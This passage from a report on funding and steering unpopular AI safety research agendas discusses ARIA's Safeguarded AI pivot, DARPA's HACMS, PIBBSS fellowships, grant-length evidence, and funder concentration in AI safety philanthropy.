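In the second phase, the researchers used seL4, the verified operating system core, to separate the critical software from an ordinary camera program. They did the same on a Boeing helicopter and flew it 18 months earlier than planned. This time they gave the hackers complete control of the camera's part of the system. While the quadcopter was flying, the hackers destroyed the camera software but could not affect anything the aircraft needed to fly.

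HACMS could move this fast because much of the groundwork already existed. Fisher and colleagues wrote that DARPA's decision to fund it depended on two earlier achievements, seL4 and CompCert, a verified program for translating code into machine instructions. Nine of the person-years spent on seL4 had gone into better tools for such proofs. DARPA was also paying an established community to apply its own methods. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* describes an $18 million project for the aircraft, shared among existing groups at three companies, the University of Minnesota and the Australian laboratory that built seL4. Safeguarded AI's current work on cybersecurity is in a similar position, but its original plan relied on a world model, and nobody had built one as dependable as seL4.

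In the last phase, DARPA paid for trials and studies with military users, including teams working on ground robots and satellites. It hoped military buyers would start to ask for proofs, which would give companies a reason to hire experts. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher says the results led to a clause in a US defence act that told the Department of Defense to study such methods, though not to buy them.

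The seL4 software has lasted better than the team behind it. In 2020 its developers set up an independent foundation to fund and guide it, according to CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation*. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, employed the team but disbanded it in 2021. A spokesperson called formal methods a "mature area" with enough support elsewhere, according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. Gernot Heiser, who founded the group, said the decision came with "zero notice" and that more than half the team had already gone in the previous 12 months. The University of New South Wales offered six months of funding while he looked for more, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*.

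Other members of the community continued. By 2025, Collins Aerospace, the successor to one of the HACMS companies, was building on seL4 in PROVERS, a later DARPA programme (Collins Aerospace, 2025). DARPA, the founding funder, was again providing money, so this is only partial evidence that the community could continue without its funding.

### Fixed terms against long commitments

ARIA expects fixed terms to make directors stop weak projects sooner and to bring in people with new contacts and ideas. It says it designs programmes to outlive their founders. It made this case in an article that also advertised for new directors, and its programmes are still too young to test these claims. HACMS is better evidence, but DARPA gave it a difficult test in every phase as well as an end date, and the tests may have mattered more. Without a clear test, a director facing a deadline may be tempted to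 choose work that will look finished in time.

Short grants are risky for researchers. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, several said short grants pushed them towards quick results, and one compared short projects in the humanities to building "pre-fab houses, but no cathedrals". Only one liked short grants, saying that the expectation of new results makes people work harder. Scientists naturally prefer longer grants, so their complaints alone don't show that long grants produce better research.

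Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared life scientists who had long, flexible support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with scientists on NIH grants, which had shorter review cycles and more closely defined projects. The Howard Hughes scientists did better. Azoulay told MIT News that people who try a new direction must believe that nobody will punish them for failing at first. This applies to anyone who joins an unpopular agenda. But according to the blog Nintil, the reported effect is probably too large to be true, and the institute funds a narrow elite. Its scientists also had more freedom, so the length of their grants may explain only part of the difference.

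In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) isolated the effect of grant length by offering academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen sizes and durations. Longer grants made tenured professors slightly more willing to take risks but had no such effect on untenured academics. Researchers were also very unwilling to accept less money in return for more time.

These answers were about hypothetical grants, but they suggest that spreading the same sum over more years will attract few people, and that a five-year grant is a poor substitute for a secure job. Myers and Tham concluded that the design of a grant probably affects who applies more than it affects how the winners work. Grant design therefore matters for a seeding programme, which aims to attract people who would otherwise do something else.

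An organiser can appoint the director for a short term and still fund researchers for a long one. Suppose a funder promises a researcher five years at $100,000 a year, reviews the work after 18 months and gives a year's notice if the work is weak. A weak project then costs $250,000 instead of $500,000, and the researcher has a year to find another job. The funder has to make this promise itself, because a new director may have other plans. Safeguarded AI's researchers, whose work the director can redirect, have had less protection.

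A funder can also make a long commitment by paying for a whole stage of training. The lawyer Henry Manne, who did much to establish the economic study of law in the United States, ran a programme that supported economics students through a law degree. Muehlhauser reports that 16 of its 33 fellows found academic posts, mostly in law schools. They were probably strong candidates already, but if half of an agenda's doctoral students found university posts, it would soon have many more supervisors.

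### When transformative AI seems close

Some organisers expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, within a few years, so they doubt there is time for doctorates. Iliad gave this reason for its extra fellowships of 11 to 14 weeks, writing that "the sooner we can onboard people into the alignment field, the better".

The strength of this argument depends on how likely AI is to overtake the work in any given year. If that chance is p, then:

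chance of finishing in time = (1 − p)^(number of years needed)

If there is a 10% chance each year that AI overtakes the work, a four-year doctorate has a 66% chance of finishing in time. That falls to 41% at 20% a year and 24% at 30%. A three-month fellowship has a 95% chance even at 20% a year. But students do research before they graduate, so a doctorate that AI overtakes in its third year is not a complete waste.

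Quick cohorts also depend on somebody else's money. A PIBBSS fellow costs $30,000, so $1.2 million pays for 40 fellows, who spend a total of ten person-years in the programme. If each needs at least six weeks of preparation, they do little more than five person-years of research. The same sum would employ three researchers for four years at $100,000 a year each. Even if transformative AI arrived after only three years, and each researcher had spent the first three months learning, they would have done more than eight person-years of research.

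The fellowship does better if people stay and other funders pay them. If 30% stayed, those 12 of the 40 fellows could add 33 person-years over the rest of those three years, and their salaries would cost another $3.3 million. An organiser who chooses quick cohorts because time is short should therefore get funders to promise that money before the first cohort starts. Otherwise the programme will spend most of the remaining time teaching people who then leave.

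Resolution's founders were also worried about time, but chose experienced researchers and computing over training new researchers. This should produce results sooner if those experienced researchers exist. For an agenda with only a handful of experts, a short fellowship may be the only way to find more.

Short cohorts leave an agenda with few people who can teach, because junior recruits will never become supervisors if they are funded for only a few months at a time. Short projects also suit questions that somebody has already stated clearly, but many unpopular agendas consist mainly of speculative ideas. PIBBSS's three months proved too short for ideas of that kind.

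AI may shorten some of these stages. ARIA turned Safeguarded AI towards cybersecurity partly because AI was improving faster than it had expected, and systems that can write proofs should save verification researchers years of work. They will speed up university hiring much less. If transformative AI takes 15 years to arrive, an agenda built only on short programmes may have hundreds of alumni and almost no professors. An organiser who is unsure of the timeline can spend most of the budget on short programmes and still fund a few doctorates for the best people they find. Three four-year doctorates at an illustrative $50,000 a year would cost $600,000, the same as one cohort of 20 fellows.

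## Changing direction during the programme

The reasoning behind a programme can go out of date while its researchers are still under contract. Dalrymple published his thesis for Safeguarded AI in February 2024, and within about two years ARIA had dropped two of its main parts. PIBBSS changed more gradually, but its supporters disagreed about how far it could move towards popular research without losing its purpose.

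### How ARIA changed the plan

ARIA opened the call for an £18 million machine learning organisation on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. In August it was still looking for applicants. According to ARIA's *Phase 1 Safeguarded AI Programme*, teams that had missed the earlier preparatory round could send three pages by 17 August, and the successful ones would discuss their ideas with programme staff. ARIA stopped the call close to the October deadline.

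Dalrymple explained the decision that November in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the applicants, and the technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised he could, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him. Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, supported this. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the new organisation was supposed to develop.

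ARIA then reviewed the applications area and cancelled its second phase, in which teams in two to four fields would have built finished products or run trials. ARIA turned to cybersecurity instead. Dalrymple's first idea was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. The firewall would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires.

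Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director in spring 2026. In the revised thesis she published in May, ARIA moved the £18 million to verification tools and made cybersecurity their first use. After its first cybersecurity call closed in July, ARIA began accepting further proposals at any time and reviewing them every quarter. It also moved Safeguarded AI from a funding area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

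### The assumptions that failed

The machine learning organisation made sense only if general-purpose models would not learn to do its work on their own. In 2025 there was already some evidence that they would. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) reported that in one set of tests, AI systems' success at verifying programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These tests started from a specification already in mathematical form, so they are little evidence of whether an AI system can describe a power grid accurately. ARIA kept funding research on that.

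Quinn Dougherty, who writes the newsletter, covered the cancellation in *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), an edition under its old name. Dougherty thought ARIA's forecast was roughly right but was surprised that Dalrymple's team had not anticipated it when they wrote the plan. Dougherty speculated that the team might have become nervous about giving so much money to a brand-new organisation whose incentives would be hard to control, but offered no evidence and doubted this explanation because the team should have foreseen that problem too.

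ARIA had at least considered the risk, and in its June call it asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, given general progress in AI. But the call opened more than halfway through the year of surprises that Dalrymple described, so ARIA could probably have made the same decision in June and saved the applicants a summer's work.

The applications area depended on a different assumption. ARIA wanted to demonstrate a way of providing AI that was much less risky than giving customers a general-purpose chatbot. This would have been most valuable if developers had withheld models with dangerous uses from the public. When ARIA cancelled the second phase, it wrote that progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that developers might do this.

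In its original thesis, ARIA also aimed to build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, the programs that block any action without a valid safety proof. By May 2026 ARIA considered a timely agreement less likely. Dalrymple is more pessimistic. According to the summary published with *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he thinks the hope of worldwide coordination ended when China set out to overcome its dependence on foreign chipmaking technology.

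This last failure damaged the plan most. A gatekeeper on a power grid limits the AI system that runs the grid, but not AI systems that others run without one. If countries will not agree to use gatekeepers, even a perfect one protects only the places that install it. ARIA therefore changed its aim from restricting powerful AI to making society harder to damage, which it calls resilience.

ARIA's change of direction does not show that guaranteed safe AI is technically impossible. ARIA learned that companies would release powerful models and that governments were unlikely to agree in time, but not whether anyone can model a grid well enough for a useful guarantee. It cancelled the work on training a provably safe controller and most of the work on deploying one, so the critics' objection that the world is too complicated to model remains untested.

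### Applicants and researchers after the change

The applicants for the £18 million lost the most. ARIA had asked for a proposal of 30 to 50 pages, with plans for a board, security and recruitment, and preferably letters from people who had agreed to join. Applicants also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA had paid up to five teams to prepare, but anyone could apply, and the other teams had to cover their own costs. The pledges were to be conditional on ARIA's award, so any already obtained would have lapsed. Dougherty had heard of at least one promising venture that began because of the call, and did not think its founders were giving up.

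Cancelling the call before the deadline was better than reading every proposal and rejecting them all. The organiser of a similar call could also state at the start what would lead them to cancel it, and pay every shortlisted team for its preparation.

The cancellation also left the software teams without the intended maintainer for their platform. Under ARIA's plan, they would have finished the platform in August or September 2027 and handed its maintenance to the machine learning organisation. That organisation will not exist, and ARIA's revised thesis lists the maintenance of the tools as an open question.

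ARIA let the first-phase application teams finish their projects and considered extensions for a few of the best. When it announced the change of director, it said that the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. The mathematician John Baez, who had helped to develop some of the mathematics but was not taking part in the programme, had described a larger change. About 60 people met in Edinburgh in November 2025 to work on the programme, and Baez wrote in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that all but a few of the theory teams had been "cut off from the main project" and could now do whatever they wanted.

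Baez listed three remaining pieces of work: software for programming with category theory, a general framework for building systems out of smaller parts, and some example applications. David Jaz Myers and several colleagues were to finish the theorists' shared document, about 300 pages long, by September 2026. Baez warned that his account might contain errors. It does not necessarily contradict ARIA's, because a team can keep its contract while the director stops relying on its results.

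The mathematicians may have welcomed this, but the community lost the common product that had connected its separate projects. A category theorist whose work no longer feeds into Safeguarded AI has little reason to stay with the agenda when the contract ends.

### A popular neighbour

In June 2025, ARIA described its aim as provable safety guarantees for transformative AI. Its programme page now describes fleets of AI agents that model and verify critical systems. AI, which was mainly what ARIA wanted to make safe, is now mainly its tool for verification.

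Many other people now want to use AI in this way. In December 2025, Willison (2025) shared Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Harmonic, a company whose AI system writes mathematical proofs, had just raised $120 million. A few months later, Dougherty complained in *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2026) that the field had grown too large for one newsletter to cover.

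Dougherty had already dropped "Guaranteed Safe AI" from the newsletter's name because it sounded too much like science fiction and "guarantee" did not suggest several imperfect layers of defence. Dougherty also saw more value in fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody was doing. So at least one person outside ARIA had moved in the same direction, though Dougherty had also received a grant for work on securing AI with formal methods.

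ARIA says its programmes should achieve things that are unlikely to happen without it. Dalrymple cancelled the machine learning call because others would probably develop the same capabilities anyway. That argument now also applies to some of the verification tools. If investors are paying for AI systems that write proofs, those systems may not need public money.

ARIA has a stronger case for funding work that investors have less reason to fund. Its theorists want one mathematical language for systems that combine software with chance and physical processes. A company that checks computer code doesn't need such a language. Dougherty also expects that, by default, nobody will use the new proof-writing systems to make AI more secure. The threat is serious because AI models have reportedly found thousands of security flaws, including one in the Linux operating system that had gone unnoticed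 since 2003, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter encouraging applications for ARIA's cybersecurity funding.

The cybersecurity work keeps part of the founding idea by applying the gatekeeper's rule to programs instead of actions. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use if they put it in a containment vessel. Similarly, an AI system works inside a sealed container and writes a piece of software along with a proof that it meets certain criteria. Only the proven software leaves the container. ARIA still lists controllers with a monitor and a safe backup among its possible later applications, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

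The change also suited the people who took charge. Ammann had published work on resilience before she became director. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA, was due to become ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. Dalrymple proposed the firewall before Fisher arrived, but he already knew she was coming and cited HACMS as a reason to think it would work. Their experience makes success in cybersecurity more likely, but it may also have made cybersecurity seem the obvious choice.

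### How much mainstream work PIBBSS could take

Ammann had already defended a change of direction at PIBBSS. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd wrote that moving towards mainstream interpretability might bring in more money but would be a mistake, because AI safety needed a home for "weird ideas". Ammann, who wanted experiments to guide theory, replied that her thinking had been changing since the summer of 2023.

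She wanted about 10–15% of each cohort to do experimental machine learning, partly because she thought a few such fellows improved the discussions. Above 20%, she would start to worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential. Joseph, an interpretability researcher who had mentored a fellow, suggested 10–20%, with about half of those fellows working on interpretability. He thought Kidd was wrong to assume that MATS could take these fellows instead, because PIBBSS was likely to accept people with unusual backgrounds whom MATS might reject, and a young field such as interpretability could use their ideas.

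Teixeira denied that PIBBSS was abandoning its founding idea, which he understood as learning about future AI by studying things that already exist, such as brains and societies. Today's AI systems can also serve as stand-ins, perhaps closer ones, as long as researchers remember that they are not the future systems themselves. He also saw a case for hosting slower theoretical work, especially since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a centre for such research, had recently changed direction.

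The proposed limits are hard to apply to a small cohort. PIBBSS listed 12 projects in 2024, so one or two experimental fellows would be within the limits and a third fellow would bring the share to 25%. An average over several years would be more useful. Kidd also objected to work that other institutions would do anyway, which a limit on experiments doesn't measure. He named Adam Shai's approach to interpretability as one of PIBBSS's highlights, although it relied on experiments with neural networks, and theorists can also do work that other institutions would do anyway.

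Ammann's argument for experiments is convincing, and Shai's success supports it. But neither side counted how many PIBBSS projects could have happened elsewhere, the figure they needed to settle the dispute.

### Telling learning from drift

An organiser can nearly always find a scientific reason for moving to a better-funded topic, so having a reason does not show that a programme has learned anything. A change of direction is better judged by which claim turned out to be false and whether the abandoned work depended on it. The machine learning organisation depended on general models not acquiring its skills in time, so Dalrymple was right to cancel it once he stopped believing that. ARIA's choice of cybersecurity over power grids is less well justified. A safer grid would also make society more resilient, and nobody had shown that the grid projects would fail. Dalrymple preferred information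 technology partly for convenience, because researchers find out sooner whether their work succeeds, which is a sensible consideration when time is short.

It also matters who decided and what they stood to gain. Dalrymple gave up part of his own plan, and ARIA already had its £59 million, so neither had to please a new funder. PIBBSS was asking for donations when it defended its turn towards experiments, which gave donors more reason to be suspicious. But ARIA's account of the cancellation involves four of its own staff and no outside researchers. Before announcing a change, an organiser could show it to two or three critics, including someone whose project would lose money.

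ARIA protected existing contracts but reserved no money for the founding question. A funder could reserve part of the budget for that question, say a fifth, and require a new director to get outside reviewers' agreement before moving it. If the agenda had failed, this rule would tie up money that could be used elsewhere, so the reviewers should be free to release it.

Slow drift is harder to notice than an announced change of direction. Suppose 10% of a programme's projects are mainstream in the first year, and the share rises by five percentage points a year. No single increase looks alarming, but by the fifth year the share is 30%. An organiser can catch this by asking an outsider each year how many of the new projects would have qualified under the original call, and how many would have been funded elsewhere. At Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity takes up more than a third of the £59 million.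 Ammann would have begun to worry about PIBBSS at a much lower share, 20% experimental work, although a fellowship for unusual ideas has more reason to set a low limit.

The last thing to check is whether anyone still works on the original question. When Timaeus joined a wider organisation, the people who had developed its theory moved with it. Guaranteed safe AI has lost its main advocate at ARIA, Dalrymple. He now puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5% and is pursuing an approach in which developers would train AI systems to become wise. He had designed Safeguarded AI so that nobody would have to trust the AI system at all. Other researchers were still discussing the agenda in autumn 2025, when the *guaranteed-safe-ai* mailing list carried announcements of monthly seminars. Within Safeguarded AI, the original question is now left mostly to the few theory teams that Baez described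 as still part of the main project.

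## Dependence on one funder and sudden loss of funding

ARIA funds the few teams still working on Safeguarded AI's original question, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Those teams could keep working through a change of direction because their salaries continued. Losing the funding would be much harder to withstand, and the damage can begin months before the last payment.

### How a funding cliff forms

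In the earlier example, a community of 40 researchers costs $4 million a year. Suppose its founding funder pays 32 of them. Funders usually approve a programme's budget for a fixed term, so grants that began in different years tend to end together. If the 32 grants ended evenly over three years, the community would have to replace about 11 salaries a year. But if they all end in the same December, it has to find $3.2 million a year at once, and its members compete for the attention of the same few donors.

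A short runway makes this worse. Suppose an organisation has enough money for six months and must give its staff two months' notice, which leaves four months to find a new grant. Coefficient Giving promises a decision within three months in its open call for training and mentoring programmes, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The organisation would have one month to write its application, and no time for a second one if the first was rejected.

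Other funders may also be unable to judge the work, because they had little reason to employ anyone who understood the agenda while the founding funder was paying for it. They may even think the founding funder left because the research was poor, when the real cause was a fixed end date or a new president.

Meanwhile, researchers start to look for jobs. Those with the best alternatives can leave first, and they are often the people who supervise newcomers or whose names would impress a new funder. Each departure weakens the next grant application, which gives the others more reason to go. Even before the money runs out, the community may lose its best chance of replacing it.

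### Measuring dependence

One measure of concentration is the sum of the squared funding shares. Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. If one funder provides 80% of a community's money and two others provide 10% each, the sum is:

0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66

Dividing 1 by this figure gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, here about 1.5. By this measure, the two small funders together add only about half as much protection as a second funder of equal size would.

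Even this estimate is too optimistic if the funds share a donor. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund received about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. If both small funders in the example got 40% of their money from the large one, the true shares would be 88%, 6% and 6%. The sum of squared shares would rise to 0.78, equivalent to about 1.3 equal funders.

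The same problem exists in 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round, according to Manifund. Even an organisation that gets half its income from each of the two gets nearly three-quarters of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, if its grants reflect those proportions.

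Donors with separate fortunes can also rely on the same advice. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 other donors on AI safety, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). If its staff lost faith in an agenda, some of those donors would probably stop funding it at about the same time.

The result also depends on whether an organiser measures the whole community or each organisation in it. Suppose five organisations of equal size each have a different funder. The figure is 0.2 for the community but 1, the maximum, for each organisation. If one funder leaves, one organisation closes and the other four continue. If the five organisations instead shared all five funders equally, each would lose a fifth of its income when one left. The measure also doesn't include when grants end, so an organiser needs a list of those dates too.

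### Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding

Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the philanthropic funding for AI safety. The sums below are Manifund's estimates, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
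| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | – | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45m | 2% |
| Six smaller funders | $32m | 6% | $93m | 5% |

On these figures, the sum of squared shares falls from 0.54 in 2025 to 0.33 in 2026, which is equivalent to AI safety as a whole going from slightly under two equal funders to about three. This happened even though Coefficient Giving more than doubled its spending. The estimates count some money twice, because some funders give to others on the list, and they leave out governments and AI companies' own research.

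The improvement depends partly on money that may arrive late. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 2026, and it offers no way to apply for one. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

Total AI safety funding can be a poor guide to how much a small agenda receives. In late 2024, Open Philanthropy considered most agent foundations work below its funding standard, according to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*. Researchers on that agenda depended on much smaller funders.

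When one funder has most of the money, its mistakes affect most of the field. Coefficient Giving has admitted it was slow to see that better AI systems were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It then increased its technical grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). During the delay, few other funders could have made up the difference.

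### Three shortages in AI safety

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and their associates. It opened in February 2022 and had given AI safety projects about $32 million by August, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. For comparison, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. The FTX Future Fund's grants included $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed that month.

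FTX's collapse gave grantees no time to prepare, and they could not safely rely on either the money they had been promised or the money they already held. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to drop out when his promised funding did not arrive, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. Others had received their grants but feared losing them, because American bankruptcy law allows claims on payments made in the 90 days before a filing. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reports that in February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return the money by the end of the month, though it did not mention the fund's grantees directly.

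Open Philanthropy later recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees with their career plans, and supported affected organisations through separate grants. The collapse is good evidence that funding can disappear suddenly, but these accounts do not show how many of the affected researchers left AI safety.

PIBBSS had a milder funding problem. Its 2024 fellowship had four named funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Cooperative AI Fund and the Foresight Institute. It still had to cut the closing retreat to save money, and later concluded that a proper ending mattered more than it had realised. When it published its review that December, it could not officially open the 2025 fellowship because its funding was not yet confirmed. It collected expressions of interest instead, partly so that it could approach suitable mentors and funders in time.

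PIBBSS had four funders but still could not count on funding for the following year. Donors can also overestimate how secure an established organisation is. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd explained that he gave only the minimum the funding request allowed, partly because he thought his money mattered less to an organisation with a large budget and a good record.

Apart Research, which runs research competitions and a laboratory for people new to AI safety, came closer to closing. In 2025 it tried to raise $954,800 in 21 days, enough to employ eight people and run its programmes for a year. It warned that it might have to shut down or cut its team drastically, according to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. By July it had raised $619,921, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*. That was 65% of the target, or enough for nearly eight months of the planned spending.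 The appeal averted an immediate crisis, but the staff would soon have had to start raising money again. A public warning of closure also encourages the most employable staff to look for other jobs.

### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security shows what can happen when a funder leaves slowly. The American foundation began a programme on international peace and security in 1984, and funded think tanks, universities and campaign groups to reduce nuclear risks. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that it gave about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32% of the roughly $47 million from all private donors. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* gives a higher figure of about $20 million a year, which would make its share 43%.

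In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation adopted the goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material, and eliminating existing stocks, by 2025. Five years later its evaluators could not see how it would meet that goal in time. In February 2021 it told grantees by email that it would leave the field. John Tierney, who runs one of the organisations it funded, told Inside Philanthropy for the article *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that he doubted anyone he knew had expected the decision.

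In *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the Arms Control Association, another grantee, reasonably asked why the foundation did not choose a better goal and stay if one was out of reach. MacArthur's leadership had also changed. John Palfrey became president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for nearly a decade, left in 2020 to run another funder. This doesn't prove why the board decided to leave, but a grantee's security can depend on one or two people inside a foundation who understand the work and will defend it.

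MacArthur gave grantees about three years to prepare and roughly $30 million in final grants. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), the largest part, $12.8 million, went to ten organisations that the rest of the field relied on. They could spend it flexibly while they looked for other donors. Another $5.5 million went towards bringing new people into the field, and smaller sums paid for research on nuclear deterrence and on the security risks of nuclear power.

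The evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Nearly half of the ten main organisations had found some replacement money. Most were worried about whether they could continue as before, and a couple thought they or the whole field were in crisis. These organisations had years of notice and generous final grants, so a small AI safety group with six months' notice should not expect to do better.

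A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Newcomers may leave early because their posts are the least secure, although people with the best alternatives are usually expected to go first. It was also risky for MacArthur to spend some of its last grants on recruiting people into a field that was about to lose its largest funder.

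The effect on each organisation depended on how much of its income came from MacArthur. The Arms Control Association received $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur. Tierney's organisation relied on MacArthur less and expected to adjust. Toma pointed out that others had few other major funders.

Toma expected a new programme at Longview Philanthropy to provide about $10 million a year, leaving a gap of only $5 million after 2023. She still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Both forecasts could be right, because a new funder may support different work from the old one, and an equally large grant to another organisation would not help a researcher who had lost a salary.

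In April 2025, the Carnegie Corporation, Longview and two other funders announced a joint fund of $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about $5 million a year, the same as the gap Toma had forecast. But her forecast had already counted Longview's money, so not all of the fund was additional, and it came more than a year after the gap was due to open. MacArthur itself commissioned the evaluation. The interviews ended while grantees were still finishing their projects, and nobody has yet shown how many of the field's researchers stayed.

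### Safeguarded AI and Resolution

Unlike the FTX grantees, Safeguarded AI's grantees know roughly when their funding will end. But many of the grants end at about the same time. The platform projects were due to finish in August or September 2027, and several of the cybersecurity projects will probably finish within a few months of that.

Most of the theorists have university posts, so they will keep their salaries even if they stop working on the agenda. An organiser who counts only job losses after 2027 could therefore miss most of the damage.

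The verification work has the best chance of finding other funding. Coefficient Giving has supported Theorem, now a start-up, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct. The OpenAI Foundation advertised for a programme director for formal methods in September 2026, but Manifund notes that the foundation later removed the advertisement, either because it had filled the post or because its plans had changed. No comparable funder has come forward for mathematical models of power grids or hospitals. If ARIA doesn't start a successor programme, work on the agenda's original question will probably suffer most.

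Resolution started with a single funder, so its concentration figure is 1. The founders who came from Timaeus have much more money than before, but Timaeus had several funders. They are still in a far better immediate position than Apart was, because the base grant would last three years at the illustrative spending rate used earlier.

Funding at that rate, $36 million a year, would be hard to replace. It is more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute in 2026 and over four times Manifund's total. Only a few of the funders in the table could cover it. One is the OpenAI Foundation, but its stake in OpenAI could compromise Resolution's independence from the AI companies.

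Resolution plans to raise money from a mix of sources once it has shown that AI systems can speed up alignment research. This order makes sense because donors like to see results. But if the results come slowly, Resolution will have little to show other donors just when Coefficient Giving is most likely to lose patience. It would be safer to invite two or three other funders to follow the research from the first year, before Resolution needs anything from them.

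### The same people and the same donors

The programmes share staff and funders. Ammann and Martínez Suñé went on from PIBBSS to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and ARIA also funded Dovetail, the agent foundations fellowship.

| Funder | Programmes it has supported | Known change |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Safeguarded AI, Dovetail and Vanessa Kosoy's laboratory, CORAL | Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027 |
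| Long-Term Future Fund | PIBBSS and Dovetail | Its managers announced in August 2026 that it would close |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | PIBBSS and Timaeus | Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder in 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | PIBBSS, Timaeus, MATS and Resolution | It expects to give much more in 2026 |

The field is less diverse than a list of these programmes suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund's closure removes a source of money that two of them had used, and a decision by ARIA can affect agent foundations as well as guaranteed safe AI. If PIBBSS had to shrink, Kosoy could also find it harder to recruit, having used its fellowship to look for researchers.

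These connections make recruiting easier but independent opinions harder to find. Most people who understand guaranteed safe AI well enough to review a large proposal have probably taken money from ARIA or worked with someone who has. A new funder would have to accept these conflicts of interest or pay an outsider to learn the subject.

### What one funder does well

An organiser with one willing funder should usually take the money. A new agenda may have no other offer, and a single funder can act much faster than a group. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for mathematicians interested in AI safety, only 12 days after their first conversation. Coefficient Giving explains in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member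 who investigated it.

A single funder can also support a programme before it has results, when several funders might each wait for another to go first. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that later became MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and recent cohorts have had around a hundred. This example comes from Open Philanthropy's own account of its successes, so it doesn't show how many similar grants failed.

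A single funder can also make separate projects fit together, as ARIA tried to do with its theory and software teams. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the 2025 letter that a funder can take this too far, coming to believe that it has all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". ARIA's researchers were close to being treated this way.

Every extra funder also takes time. If a director spends three weeks a year on applications and reports for each one, five funders take 15 weeks. An organisation with three or four staff can hardly spare its director for that long.

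### Why more funders may not be enough

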